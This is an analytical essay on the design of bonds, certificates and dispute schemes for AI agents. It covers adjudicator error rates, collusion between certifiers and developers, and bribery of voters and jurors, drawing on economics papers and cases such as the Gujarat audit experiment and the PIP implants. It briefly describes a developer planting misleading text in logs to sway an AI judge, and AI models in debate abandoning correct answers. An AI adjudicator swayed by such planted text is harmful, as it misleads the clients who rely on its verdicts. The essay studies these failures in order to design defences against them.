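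Several different models might correct one another's errors. Kota tested this on 1,189 Kalshi questions, with GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B working from the same search results. Kota scored the answers against Kalshi's rulings, and always answering "no" would have scored 59%.

The best of the three models was right 82.42% of the time. A confidence-weighted vote among them raised this only to 83.43%, because they tended to get the same questions wrong. When the models debated before answering, accuracy fell to about 76%. Kota attributes the drop to models abandoning correct answers when others were confidently wrong. An AI judge hearing arguments from the developer's AI and the challenger's AI could be misled in the same way.

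For a scheme designer, the most useful result is that the models were right 97.87% of the time on the 47% of questions where all three agreed with high confidence. It follows that the weighted vote was right on only about 71% of the rest. Kota proposes settling the first group automatically and sending the others to people. If a certificate scheme had 100 disputes like these, the models would settle 47 and get about one wrong, and the other 53 would go to an expert panel or a jury.

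Newer models would probably do better than the ones in either study. But no model can determine what the question's writer meant by "suit", or use evidence that only the developer holds. In a bond dispute, the developer also writes the logs and might plant text in them to mislead the AI judge. Rahman and colleagues list such manipulation among the risks of AI adjudicators, and a model's accuracy on ordinary market questions is weak evidence of how well it would resist it.

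Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, propose a market in which an AI model checks evidence first, and people can then stake money to dispute its verdict. The verdict plays the role that a bonded proposal plays on Polymarket. They argue that a model suits this job because checking evidence is easier than producing it. They rejected the usual ways of paying checkers for agreeing with one another, because the checkers could also be traders with an interest in the result.

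Hossain and colleagues' main example is a market on which of two AI models is better at some task. Traders place bets and submit test questions with answers as evidence. Once enough questions have come in, the market picks a winner at random, with better odds for the model that answered more of them correctly. They prove that traders can gain almost nothing by hiding evidence or misreporting their beliefs.

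Pooling tests is useful for certificates. Outsiders could each send the purchasing agent a few permitted fake invoices, and an AI judge could reject duplicates and invalid tests before anyone counts the results. But the random draw would be unacceptable for a bond. At one possible setting of the formula (a temperature of 0.1), a side with 60% support would still lose 12% of the time, so a firm could lose $40,000 by chance even with most of the support on its side.

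### What an adjudicator's mistakes cost

An adjudicator's mistakes hurt careful developers only if someone disputes their certificates, but mistakes also encourage such disputes. A dispute bond of about $1,053 is enough to deter people from disputing every certificate without checking it only if the adjudicator is never wrong. If the adjudicator gets 10% of cases wrong, these blind challengers win some disputes against careful developers, and the bond has to exceed $3,256 to deter them. At a 25% error rate, it has to exceed $7,586. If a scheme keeps the $1,053 bond with an unreliable adjudicator, it will attract blind challengers, and careful developers will face more disputes and lose some of them.

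Suppose the worst case, in which someone disputes every certificate once a year. The earlier formula for the smallest bond then gives these figures.

| Share of cases the adjudicator gets wrong | Smallest bond that deters | Average yearly loss for a careful developer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $20,000 | $0 |
| 10% | $25,000 | $2,500 |
| 25% | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| 40% | $100,000 | $40,000 |
| 50% | No bond works | – |

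An adjudicator with a seemingly tolerable error rate can still punish mostly innocent firms. Suppose it rules on 1,000 certificates, 50 of which are false, and is right 90% of the time. It would take the bonds of 45 careless firms and 95 careful ones, or about two careful firms for every careless one. Careful firms would then have good reason to leave the scheme.

Requiring two adjudicators to agree before anyone loses a bond prevents most wrongful losses if their mistakes are independent. If each is wrong 10% of the time, together they would wrongly take ten bonds, compared with 95 for a single adjudicator, and still take about 40 of the 50 they should. The smallest bond that deters stays at $25,000, and a careful developer's average loss falls from $2,500 a year to $250. Judging by Kota's results, two AI models would not achieve this because they often make the same mistakes. A jury and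 a panel of fraud investigators would come closer.

### Signs of a failing adjudicator

The most direct way to test an adjudicator is to send it disputes with known answers. A few tests will catch only a very bad adjudicator. If it gets three of 20 wrong, its true error rate could be from about 3% to 38%, so the scheme should keep adding cases over the years. Sending the same dispute twice, some months apart, is easier because nobody needs to know the right answer. If the verdicts differ, at least one is wrong, but matching verdicts are only weak evidence that the adjudicator is right, as Qwen Max's answers show.

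The scheme's own records can also show warning signs, such as the number of disputes growing faster than the number of claims. Where people vote on disputes, the operators should check how often the same few voters decide the result and how often a voter stood to gain or lose money from it. They should also check when rules were changed, since a clarification that is issued after a dispute begins and favours one side is hard to explain innocently.

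Challengers may notice a failing adjudicator before the operators do. Challengers who start asking who the voters are before they look at the evidence expect the voters to matter more than the evidence. Those who stop disputing certificates they know are false expect to lose, and the drop in disputes will look like an improvement. The operators can check for this by asking people who reported a fault privately why they didn't file a challenge.

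## Collusion between the certifier and the developer

Adjudicators and challengers have much less to correct when the certifier does its job. In the worked example, a developer that drops its safeguards saves $20,000 a year, so it can offer the certifier up to that much to certify that the safeguards still work. The client, who bears the losses from any breaches, does not know about the deal.

Instead of paying the certifier in cash, the developer can promise to renew its contract, send it other agents to certify or buy consulting from it. Such a promise is very hard to prove because nobody has to write it down.

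### Why a bribed supervisor can be worthless

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) studied a principal who wants work done, an agent who does it, and a supervisor who reports on the agent. In one example, an engineer samples a worker's output and tells the owner how many pieces are faulty. If the owner can see every payment between the other two, paying the engineer a fixed wage is enough, since the engineer gains nothing by lying. If the worker can pay the engineer secretly, the two will choose whichever report earns them the most together and split the money. The owner then learns nothing from the reports and does better without an engineer.

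That result assumes the owner observes only that the pieces arrived. If the owner later sees something related to their quality, the engineer's pay can depend on it, which gives the engineer a reason to be strict. A certifier's bond works the same way, because a proved breach doesn't depend on what the certifier wrote. Tirole also finds that collusion costs the principal nothing when the supervisor is indifferent to risk and bears the full financial result. An insurer that certifies agents and pays for their breaches with its own money comes close to meeting these conditions, which is the best argument for AIUC-1's combined roles.

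A developer can also pay a certifier to skip the inspection rather than falsify its result. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extend Tirole's model to cases where the agent pays the supervisor not to look. They find that the principal can ignore this kind of deal if supervision is likely to produce information at low cost. Testing whether an AI agent will pay a fake supplier costs little, but fully reviewing its code and permissions does not, so deals to skip the full review are more likely. The paperwork may look normal under either kind of deal, but planted faults would reveal both, since a certifier that didn't look and one that lied will both pass a faulty agent.

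In *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (1993), Fred Kofman and Jacques Lawarrée model a firm whose owner can use an internal auditor, who may collude with the manager, and an external one, who costs more but is assumed to be honest. The owner doesn't need the external auditor every time, because the possibility of a random external check makes collusion riskier for the internal auditor.

### When a certifier refuses a bribe

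A certifier offered a one-off bribe can compare it with what it would lose if someone exposed the false certificate. It refuses if

chance of exposure × (certifier's bond + value of its future fees) > bribe

Suppose each certificate earns the certifier a profit of $1,000 a year. At the 10% interest rate used earlier, a client that never leaves is worth $10,000. Suppose also that exposure costs the certifier its bond and all its clients. To make it refuse $20,000, the bond has to exceed these amounts:

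| Chance of exposure | Total the certifier must stand to lose | Bond with 1 client | Bond with 10 clients | Bond with 100 clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (independent inspections) | $40,000 | $30,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 5% (only proved breaches) | $400,000 | $390,000 | $300,000 | $0 |
| 1% | $2,000,000 | $1,990,000 | $1,900,000 | $1,000,000 |

Who inspects the agent matters as much as the bond. The developer's $40,000 bond deters it only because inspections have a 50% chance of exposing a false certificate. If the certifier does those inspections and takes a bribe, the developer loses the bond only if a breach is proved, and its expected loss falls from $20,000 a year to $2,000. It could then pay the certifier $18,000 and still break even. The certifier may also save the cost of examining the agent, which gives it another reason to accept.

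The table assumes that each certifier takes only one bribe, which makes large certifiers look safe. A certifier with 100 clients has future fees worth $1 million, but it could collect $2 million by taking a bribe from every client. If only proved breaches expose false certificates, selling them to 46 clients is already profitable, because the certifier collects $920,000 and loses about $906,000 on average. A bond of about $10,100 per certificate would make even selling to all 100 clients unprofitable, provided the bonds are pooled and the certifier loses the whole pool if any false certificate is exposed.

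Repeat business can also be worth much more than a cash bribe. A developer with 20 agents to certify is worth $200,000 to this certifier. If only proved breaches expose false certificates, passing one bad agent costs the certifier an average of $50,000, so it would rather pass the agent than lose the account. The developer can apply this pressure just by mentioning that it is considering other certifiers.

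### Strausz on prices and competition

The condition implies that a certifier needs profits to lose. Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, works this out for a whole market. In each period a new producer arrives with one item, whose quality lies anywhere between 0 and 1 and which only the producer knows. A certifier can examine the item and publish its true quality, or take a bribe and award the top grade. Buyers discover the quality after using the item and never trust the certifier again after one false grade. Rearranged, the condition for honesty is

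λ(1 − p) ≤ δ ÷ (1 − δ) × (1 − 2p)(p − c)

The left side is what a bribe is worth to the certifier. The price of a certificate is p, and the worst producer would pay up to 1 − p for a false top grade. Each dollar of bribe is worth λ to the certifier, which is less than a dollar if the bribe has to take an awkward form such as a consulting contract. The right side is the future profit the certifier would lose. Only producers with quality above 2p buy certificates, c is the cost of an examination, and δ is the value to the certifier today of a dollar of profit next period.

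When a certificate's price rises, only the better producers certify, so uncertified items sell for more and the largest bribe shrinks. The profit at stake is highest at the monopoly price, but just above that price it falls only slightly while the largest bribe keeps shrinking. Strausz therefore finds that honesty can require a price above the monopoly price. This happens only for a narrow range of δ in the simplest case, where examinations are free and bribes keep their full value. The monopoly price of 0.25 supports honesty if δ is at least 0.857, and the price most favourable to honesty, 0.293, lowers that minimum only to 0.854. More practically, fees have to stay well above costs. If δ is 0.9, a certifier whose examinations cost nothing must still charge at least 0.13.

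Competition makes it harder for certifiers to stay honest, because two certifiers that share the market equally each face the same bribe as a single certifier would, but have half as much future profit to lose. If δ is 0.9, a single certifier can stay honest at any price from 0.13 to 0.42, but no price keeps two certifiers honest. Strausz concludes that price competition will end with one certifier, charging the lowest price that buyers still find credible.

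This threatens schemes that let anyone certify. ERC-8004, for example, lets clients choose among validators, and if validators compete on price, their fees may fall towards the cost of the work. In the purchasing example, a certifier with no profits to lose would need a bond of more than $40,000 to refuse the bribe, even with good inspections. An open scheme can require such bonds or set fixed fees.

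The case for a single certifier is weaker if certifiers get work often. A period in Strausz's model is one job, so a certifier that examines several agents a week should value the next job's profit almost as highly as today's. If δ is 0.99, the same condition would allow up to 16 equal certifiers to stay honest. But the model also assumes that buyers learn the truth after every purchase. A client of the purchasing agent may learn nothing until a breach years later, which makes bribes safer and reduces the number of certifiers that can stay honest.

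Strausz applies the same reasoning to the US Sarbanes–Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the auditor Arthur Andersen approved Enron's false accounts. The act restricts the consulting that auditors may sell to companies they audit. Strausz warns that this could backfire because it reduces the future income that keeps auditors honest. But consulting income from the audited company can also be the bribe, as he says it allegedly was for Andersen. A certifier should be free to earn income from other clients, which it would lose in a scandal, but not to sell extra services to the developer it is judging.

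### How little an honest certifier may reveal

Even a certifier that never takes bribes may have reasons to disclose little. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that in a range of markets a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above a minimum standard.

Strausz's market, with free examinations, shows why. If the certifier publishes exact qualities, its most profitable fee is 0.25. Half of the producers pay it, so the certifier earns an average of 0.125 per producer. Suppose it instead gives everyone the same certificate, which tells buyers nothing about quality, and buyers assume that any uncertified item is worthless. A certified item then sells for the average quality, 0.5, and every producer will pay nearly that much to be certified, so the certifier earns up to four times as much.

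Lizzeri also finds that competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything. This result differs from Strausz's because Lizzeri assumes that certifiers keep to the disclosure rule they announce, while Strausz assumes that they publish exact grades but can take bribes. A scheme with many certifiers may therefore produce more detailed certificates and more false ones.

Other models also lead to simple certificates. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, conclude that pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what information to provide, and that a higher pass mark would make the market more efficient. In Fazeli's credit-rating model (*Competition in Certification Markets*, 2019), the leading rater sets a high standard and its competitor sets the minimum. A developer without safeguards would go to the lenient certifier, so clients need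 to know who issued an agent's certificate.

*Informational opacity and honest certification*, by Pollrich and Wagner, finds that less precise certificates make bribery less of a threat because they limit the bribes that producers are willing to pay. The developer of an unsafe agent would pay more to have it ranked the safest of 100 agents than to get it a "pass" that 80 of them have.

### The Gujarat experiment

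The strongest field evidence comes from Gujarat, where Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator. It covered 473 industrial plants that had to submit yearly pollution audits. They randomly assigned about half the plants to keep the usual audit system and the rest to a reformed one.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | A random draw |
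| Who paid | The plant, about $480 | A central pool, $900 |
| Back-checks (second measurements) used to judge auditors | None | 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Pay linked to accuracy | No | From the second year |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The price of an audit was already a warning sign under the usual system. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost about $800, but plants and auditors said a report could be bought for $200 to $300, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. A client should likewise be suspicious of a certificate that costs less than the tests it describes.

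The readings also looked wrong. For soot and dust from boilers, 73% of the usual auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. In the back-checks, only 19% of readings were in that range, and 59% were above the limit. Certificates for purchasing agents could show the same pattern. If the pass mark is 95 blocked invoices out of 100, and most agents score 95 or 96, someone should repeat the tests.

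Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at plants in the reformed one. This suggests that the reform changed the reports and didn't just attract better auditors.

Six months after the last audits, the reformed plants also had lower emissions than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network behind the project, reports a 28% reduction. Most of it came from water pollutants and from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The regulator's penalties explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Likewise, honest certificates change what developers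 do only if a bad result has consequences for them.

The experiment can't show which part of the reform mattered, because every treated plant got random assignment, central payment at a higher fee, and back-checks together. The accuracy bonus came a year later, and reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when it began, which suggests it had its own effect. But the researchers didn't randomise the bonus separately, so another change at the same time could explain the rise. They think the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, for instance, auditors could keep the higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant.

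Gujarat adopted the reforms across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors at random, so neither the regulator's staff nor the auditors can choose who audits which plant, and plants pay a fixed cost. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the back-checks could in time collude with the auditors too.

### Credit ratings before 2008

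Before 2008, banks packaged home loans into securities that needed top ratings to sell, and the issuers paid the agencies that rated them. The official US inquiry into the financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded.

In *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro model a market in which a credit rating agency may inflate a rating to win business, and an issuer may ask several agencies for ratings and publish only the best. Because of this second practice, called ratings shopping, a market with two agencies can be less efficient than a market with one. In the model, agencies are more likely to inflate ratings in a boom and when many investors take ratings on trust.

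Shopping for a certifier can mislead buyers even if every certifier is honest. Suppose three certifiers each pass a careless purchasing agent by mistake 20% of the time, independently. A developer that tries all three has a 49% chance of getting at least one certificate. The scheme can prevent this by recording each test when it begins and publishing the result whether or not the agent passes. In 2008, New York's attorney general got credit rating agencies to accept a related rule, which required issuers to pay for ratings upfront.

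Other evidence points to pressure on the rating agencies. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two teams at one agency, in which the team that monitored existing ratings judged complex securities more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side. They also cite a comparison of an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn's *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011) found that the established agencies' ratings rose and became less informative when Fitch grew into a serious competitor to Moody's and Standard & Poor's.

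It would have been hard to design a bond for these ratings, because a triple-A rating means that default is very unlikely, and one default doesn't prove that false. A rule that forfeited the bond after many defaults would have worked in 2008, but the bond would have had to be enormous, because one fall in house prices hit thousands of securities at once. The agencies did eventually pay, but long after the fees had stopped mattering to the people who earned them. Standard & Poor's settled with the US government and states for about $1.4 billion in 2015, and Moody's for $864 million in 2017.

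AIG and specialist bond insurers had promised to cover losses on many of these securities, so they had a strong reason to examine them. They also misjudged the risk, and AIG needed a government rescue of up to $182 billion. An insurer with its own money at stake is harder to bribe, but it can make the same mistake as the certifier, especially if it relies on the certifier's work.

### The PIP breast implants

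The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) needed a certificate to sell breast implants in the European Union. It chose and paid the German firm TÜV Rheinland to audit its quality system. PIP then filled many implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland usually announced its visits, and PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that he had ordered staff to hide the evidence. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010 after reports that the implants were rupturing unusually often. About 300,000 women around the world had received PIP implants.

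The courts have not treated this as bribery, and TÜV Rheinland says that PIP deceived it. The case is still relevant to collusion because a certifier that doesn't check leaves its client in the same position as one that takes bribes. Even without a secret deal, a certifier that surprises its clients with laboratory tests may lose them to one that doesn't.

The courts disagreed for years about what the certifier owed patients. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits or test the products, but they had to act on signs that a device might break the rules. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that patients could in principle claim damages from a certifier that failed in its duties. In 2021, a Paris appeal court found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

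PIP went into liquidation in 2010, and its insurance did little for the victims. Its policy with Allianz covered only harm in France and paid at most €3 million per incident, or about €100 for each of the roughly 30,000 French women with the implants. A limit this low also gave Allianz little reason to check the gel.

A certifier's bond could have helped, depending on what the certifier promised. If TÜV Rheinland had posted money on the claim that the implants contained the approved gel, testing a few of them would have shown whether the claim was true, and the company would have had a strong reason to run those tests itself. If it had claimed only that it followed the audit rules, the 2017 ruling suggests it might have kept the money. The EU now requires unannounced visits at least once every five years, but the manufacturer still chooses and pays the certifier.

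### Remedies and their limits

Random assignment prevents developers from choosing lenient certifiers and certifiers from winning work by being lenient. It also solves part of the problem Strausz describes, because certifiers no longer compete on price and the scheme can fix a fee above cost. But Gujarat's plants were legally required to submit audits, whereas a developer in a voluntary scheme can move to another that lets it choose its certifier. The assigned certifiers also have to apply the same standard, or developers will think the result depends on which certifier they happened to get.

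Recent proposals for AI audits deal more with who may be an auditor than with who chooses one. The 2025 text of California's AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report misconduct. An early version of California's SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits. Neither version would have had the state assign or pay a developer's auditor. The legal defence would also have made a false certificate more valuable, so a developer could have offered a larger bribe for one. Anyone relying on an audit under these bills, or under Illinois's SB 315, should check who picks, pays and can dismiss the auditor.

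Pooled fees break the link between a certifier's income and its verdicts. Each developer pays the same amount into a fund, which pays the certifier regardless of the verdict. The developer can still offer a bribe, and whoever controls the fund can favour friends. Having clients pay instead also has drawbacks. Stahl and Strausz (2017), in *Certification and Market Transparency*, point out that sellers use certification to signal quality, while buyers use it to inspect what they are offered. A good developer can pay for one certificate and prove its quality to every client, but separate clients may each pay to check the same agent.

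Tirole thinks long relationships make secret deals easier to sustain, and rotating certifiers limits the value of those relationships. If a certifier has to leave after three years, a new client is worth at most about $1,700 in profits after the first year, instead of $10,000. But Gujarat already barred firms from auditing a plant for more than three years in a row, and the false reports continued because the plant also chose the next auditor. Each new certifier also has to learn how the agent works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where this is expensive.

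Second audits make a false certificate more likely to be exposed. If the scheme re-examines a random 20% of certificates and detects every false one it re-examines, the certifier will refuse a $20,000 bribe once it stands to lose more than $100,000 if caught. The second auditor should not expect favours from the first. In Gujarat, engineering colleges did the second audits, and they did none of the first audits of the plants in the sample. The second audit should also happen before the agent changes, and without notice so that the developer can't switch the safeguards back on for the day.

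Rewards for informers work best when a deal involves several people. If five employees at the certifier and the developer know that the safeguards are off, and each could collect $20,000 by reporting it, keeping them all quiet could cost $100,000, five times what the developer saves. US law already gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of the money recovered, usually 15% to 30%. The reward gives employees a reason to save evidence, but it can also tempt one of them to demand money for silence, or to switch off a safeguard and then report it. Paying only after a second audit confirms the report, and refusing to pay anyone who caused the fault, helps prevent the simplest of these abuses. These rules don't prevent a deal between two people who both expect to gain more from next year's contract than from the reward.

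## Collusion among challengers, voters and insurers

Second audits and rewards for informers protect clients from a captured certifier as long as the auditors and informers don't collude with it. But challengers, voters and insurers can also collude, and checkers can fail together without colluding.

### A developer that challenges itself

In the worked example, half of a forfeited $40,000 bond goes to the challenger and the scheme burns the rest. If the challenger secretly works for the developer, together they lose only the burned $20,000. With a 50% chance of exposure, switching off the safeguards then costs the developer an average of $10,000 a year and saves it $20,000. To deter the developer again, the bond has to double to $80,000, which doubles the capital cost to $8,000 a year.

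The scheme could burn more of the bond, but honest challengers would then earn less. The table gives the smallest bond that deters a developer whose accomplice collects the reward, and what an honest challenger could earn from the same bond.

| Share paid to the challenger | Smallest bond that deters | Reward for an honest challenger | Share of false certificates at which a $1,000 check pays |
|---|---|---|---|
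| 10% | $44,444 | $4,444 | 22.5% |
| 25% | $53,333 | $13,333 | 7.5% |
| 50% | $80,000 | $40,000 | 2.5% |
| 75% | $160,000 | $120,000 | 0.8% |

Paying challengers 10% of the bond ties up little more capital than before, but nobody has a reason to check until more than a fifth of certificates are false. Paying them 75% makes checking attractive but requires a bond four times the original size. The last column assumes that honest challengers collect the reward whenever they find a fault. If an accomplice claims it first half the time, the percentages in that column double.

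*Hollow Victory* (Lee, 2025) shows how a cheating operator on an optimistic rollup can use an accomplice to deny an honest challenger its reward. The operator, or proposer, posts a deposit D with each result, and the winner of a dispute receives a share α of it. Both sides also add a smaller deposit for the dispute, which the winner takes. Several disputes over one result can run at the same time, but only the first to finish pays the reward. A cheating proposer can therefore wait for an honest challenge, have its accomplice open a second dispute and finish that one first. Together, the proposer and its accomplice lose only (1 − α) × D, and the honest challenger gets no reward.

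Lee reports that most rollups give the winner of a dispute nearly all of the loser's deposit, so someone who challenged their own claim would lose almost nothing. Arbitrum guarantees the winner only 1%, although the token holders who govern it can award more.

A proposer without an accomplice can get much the same result by selling the right to win. It sets up an auction contract, puts up money as a guarantee, and promises that the highest bidder's dispute will finish first. Challengers who would otherwise get nothing will bid almost the full reward. The winner pays the second-highest bid, which goes to the proposer. If n bidders value the reward at amounts spread evenly over a range μ, the proposer's average loss is

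(1 − α) × D + 2μ ÷ (n + 1)

With an $80,000 deposit, half of it paid out, three bidders and a range of $2,000, the proposer loses $41,000 instead of $80,000. More bidders bring the loss closer to $40,000, so competition among challengers helps a cheating proposer. Some passages of the paper describe the auction as raising the proposer's cost, but under this formula the auction lowers it.

Lee also overestimates how many challengers would join. The paper requires μ to exceed the entry cost times n + 1, as if every bidder won. Each of n similar bidders wins only one time in n, so μ has to exceed the entry cost times n × (n + 1). With a $100 entry cost and the same $2,000 range, Lee's condition allows 18 bidders and the corrected one allows three, with a fourth just breaking even. The attack still works after the correction, because even two bidders cut the loss to about $41,333. These results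 are proved in a model, and Lee gives no example of anyone running such an auction.

### Hiding challenges and planting more faults

One of Lee's two proposed repairs holds the reward until every dispute over the result has ended, then pays it by a fixed rule, for instance to whoever challenged first. An accomplice who challenges late therefore gains nothing. However, an attacker can watch the queue of pending transactions, copy an honest challenge and pay to have the copy processed first.

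The other repair hides challenges until it is too late to copy them. A challenger publishes a digital fingerprint of its decision and reveals the decision later. This takes two transactions instead of one. Publishing a fingerprint also hints that a challenge is coming, so Lee suggests that challengers publish fingerprints routinely, even when they have found nothing.

The purchasing agent's developer may learn of a check before the challenger files anything, because the fake test invoice appears in the agent's logs. The developer's accomplice could then file first. To prevent this, the challenger would have to publish the fingerprint before sending the invoice. Dividing the reward equally among everyone who files in time wouldn't help, because an accomplice with nine identities would collect 90% of it against one honest challenger.

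The developer can also pay a challenger to keep quiet. A report earns the challenger $20,000 and costs the developer $40,000, so both gain from any payment in between. Together they save the half of the bond that would have been burned. Paying the whole bond to the challenger would remove this gain, but a developer could then have an accomplice report the fault and lose nothing. The best protection against paid silence is that anyone else can find the same fault, and the bribed challenger can take the money and still report it under another name.

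Planting faults eases the trade-off. If the certifier plants enough of them to make checking worthwhile, the scheme can pay very little for real faults and burn nearly the whole bond. Challengers would still report real faults because they couldn't tell them from planted ones. In the example, this costs about $1,000 per certificate in fees. However, a challenger could approach the developer, whose reaction would show whether the fault was real. The developer could then buy the challenger's silence cheaply, because the reward for reporting a real fault is so small.

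Accomplices may also be willing to lose money for a while. Buterin (2018), in *Discouragement Attacks*, describes blockchain participants who reduce others' earnings, even at a cost to themselves, until those others leave. The attackers may then earn more or find it easier to attack the whole system. In the example, accomplices who took three quarters of all rewards would cut an honest challenger's average reward from $20,000 to $5,000, so checking would pay only if at least 20% of certificates were false. One sign of this is a run of winning challenges filed just after someone else's, by accounts first funded from the same source.

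### A bribe that is never paid

Suppose a dispute over a false certificate goes to 100 voters, and each voter who sides with the majority earns $100. A voter who expects the others to vote "false" then earns $100 by also voting "false". The developer publishes a contract that promises each "valid" voter $101 if the majority votes "false", and nothing if the majority votes "valid".

| Your vote | Majority votes "false" | Majority votes "valid" |
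|---|---|---|
| "False" | $100 | $0 |
| "Valid", without the bribe | $0 | $100 |
| "Valid", with the bribe | $101 | $100 |

With the bribe, each voter earns more by voting "valid", whatever the others do. If they all vote "valid", the condition for the bribe isn't met, and the developer keeps its $40,000 bond without paying anyone. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) credits the idea to the computer scientist Andrew Miller. P is the normal reward and epsilon is the extra dollar.

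At most 49 people can vote "valid" and lose, so the developer would owe them no more than $4,949 if the attempt failed. It would profit on average if the attempt had more than an 11% chance of working. The argument is a proof, but it assumes that voters know about the bribe, trust the contract and care only about money.

One reply Buterin discusses, which he credits to Paul Sztorc, is to make voters put down deposits that they lose if they end up in the minority. With $1,000 at stake, the bribe has to exceed $1,100 per voter, and a failed attempt could cost the developer about $54,000. The developer would need to be more than 57% sure of success to try. If the attack works, though, it still costs the developer nothing, and the voters who told the truth lose their deposits. A few weeks later, Buterin (2015) argued more generally in *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* that an attacker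 large enough to succeed pays nothing.

Another defense is to let each round of voting decide who earned rewards in the previous round, so an attacker has to corrupt every later round as well. Buterin points out that if voters expect an attacker to win some distant round, they have a reason to vote with the attacker in all the rounds before it. He also notes that the attacker's deposit must be very large but not unlimited, because money far in the future is worth less today.

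Voters could also work together against the briber. If 51 vote "false" and 49 vote "valid", all 100 get paid, and the briber pays the 49. Buterin objects that if each voter chooses at random between the two, anyone who votes "valid" slightly more often earns a little more, until everyone votes "valid". To prevent this, the voters would need a binding agreement, such as one backed by deposits that they lose if they break it.

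### Appeals and rival bribes

Attackers tried these bribes on jurors at the arbitration service Kleros during its Doges on Trial pilot, where they submitted pictures of cats to a list meant for dogs. According to Kleros' *Doges On Trial Curated List Observations Part 2*, promises of payment written into the pictures won few votes, since jurors had no assurance that anyone would pay. In seven disputes, the attackers then offered bribes of the kind Buterin described, with smart contracts guaranteeing payment.

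Only 33 of the 163 votes cast under a guaranteed bribe favored the briber. One attack won two rounds, but a community member appealed, and the attack lost 0–14 in a third round with no bribe on offer.

Kleros suggests several reasons why jurors turned down the bribes. Many were supporters of the project, some may not have understood the offer, and a juror who hadn't read the bribe contract couldn't be sure it would pay. Several jurors said the bribes were too small. The pilot is direct evidence that the attack can fail, but it involved only 49 addresses, and Kleros was reporting on its own system. In the dispute that went to a final round, 20% of votes supported the outcome the briber wanted when the bribe was guaranteed, compared with 30% in earlier rounds when it wasn't. Some of those votes probably had nothing to do with the bribe.

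Appeals also raise the amount of money an attacker needs. Kleros shares the deposits of jurors who vote against the final result among those who voted for it. If every juror but one takes the bribe and a later jury reverses the verdict, the lone dissenter collects all the other jurors' deposits. The attacker therefore has to promise each juror more than the dissenter would collect. With $100 deposits, the promised bribes total at least $600 for a jury of three and $93,000 for a jury of 31.

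An attacker can get round this by offering to pay only the jurors in whichever round turns out to be the last. Such a bribe is less effective, because jurors who expect an appeal don't expect to be paid. But the pilot allowed only five appeals, so jurors in the sixth round of one dispute knew that their round was the last and that the bribe applied to them.

These protections depend on someone paying for the appeal. Nethermind's *Kleros 2.0* design notes point out that the number of jurors and the fees grow exponentially with the number of appeals. If each appeal doubles the jury and adds one juror, and each juror earns $50, a case that starts with three jurors and goes through five appeals costs $12,300 in fees. A challenger hoping for $20,000 may give up before then, so the notes recommend letting other people help fund an appeal.

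*Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, covers the case where the other side also offers a bribe. Each side promises to pay its voters if it loses, so the winner pays nothing and the loser may owe money to almost half of the voters. This discourages an attacker who doesn't know how rich its opponent is.

Suppose the developer promises $200 to each "valid" voter if "false" wins, and the challenger promises $300 to each "false" voter if "valid" wins. With the usual $100 reward for voting with the winning side, a voter's expected payout is the same for either vote if "false" wins two times in three. The side that promises more therefore wins more often but can still lose. (The post gives 60%, because its formula leaves out the $100 reward.) A commenter compares this with a takeover fight, *Unocal v. Mesa Petroleum*, in which each company made shareholders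 an offer designed to defeat the other's.

Bribing voters to vote truthfully can counter a developer's bribes only if someone on the honest side has as much at stake as the developer. If the developer posts a $40,000 bond and half of it is burned after a successful challenge, the developer would lose $40,000 but the challenger would gain only $20,000. Clients would also lose from a false certificate, but each may wait for another to pay the voters. Burning half the bond guards against developers challenging themselves, but it also leaves the challenger with less money to match the developer's bribes.

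### Secret ballots and contracts that enforce bribes

In ordinary elections, a secret ballot makes bribery unreliable because the buyer can't see how anyone voted. UMA's voters hide their votes only until the count, so a briber can check them afterwards and then pay. A scheme could keep votes secret permanently, but this may not be enough to prevent bribery.

Philip Daian, Tyler Kell, Ian Miers and Ari Juels explain why in Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018). A DAO is an organisation whose members run it by voting with tokens on a blockchain, and a dark DAO is a group that secretly buys such votes. It could work like this:

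1. The voter installs a wallet program inside trusted hardware, which proves to the buyer exactly which program is running.
2. The wallet lets the voter spend money as usual, but casts any vote the way the buyer wants.
3. The buyer's own program runs in similar hardware and proves to the voter that it will pay.
4. After the vote, the program pays everyone who kept to the deal.

The public never sees who took part. The organisers can set the program to act only once it controls enough votes, so a failed attempt may leave no trace. People who hold tokens but never vote are the easiest to recruit, since they weren't using their votes anyway.

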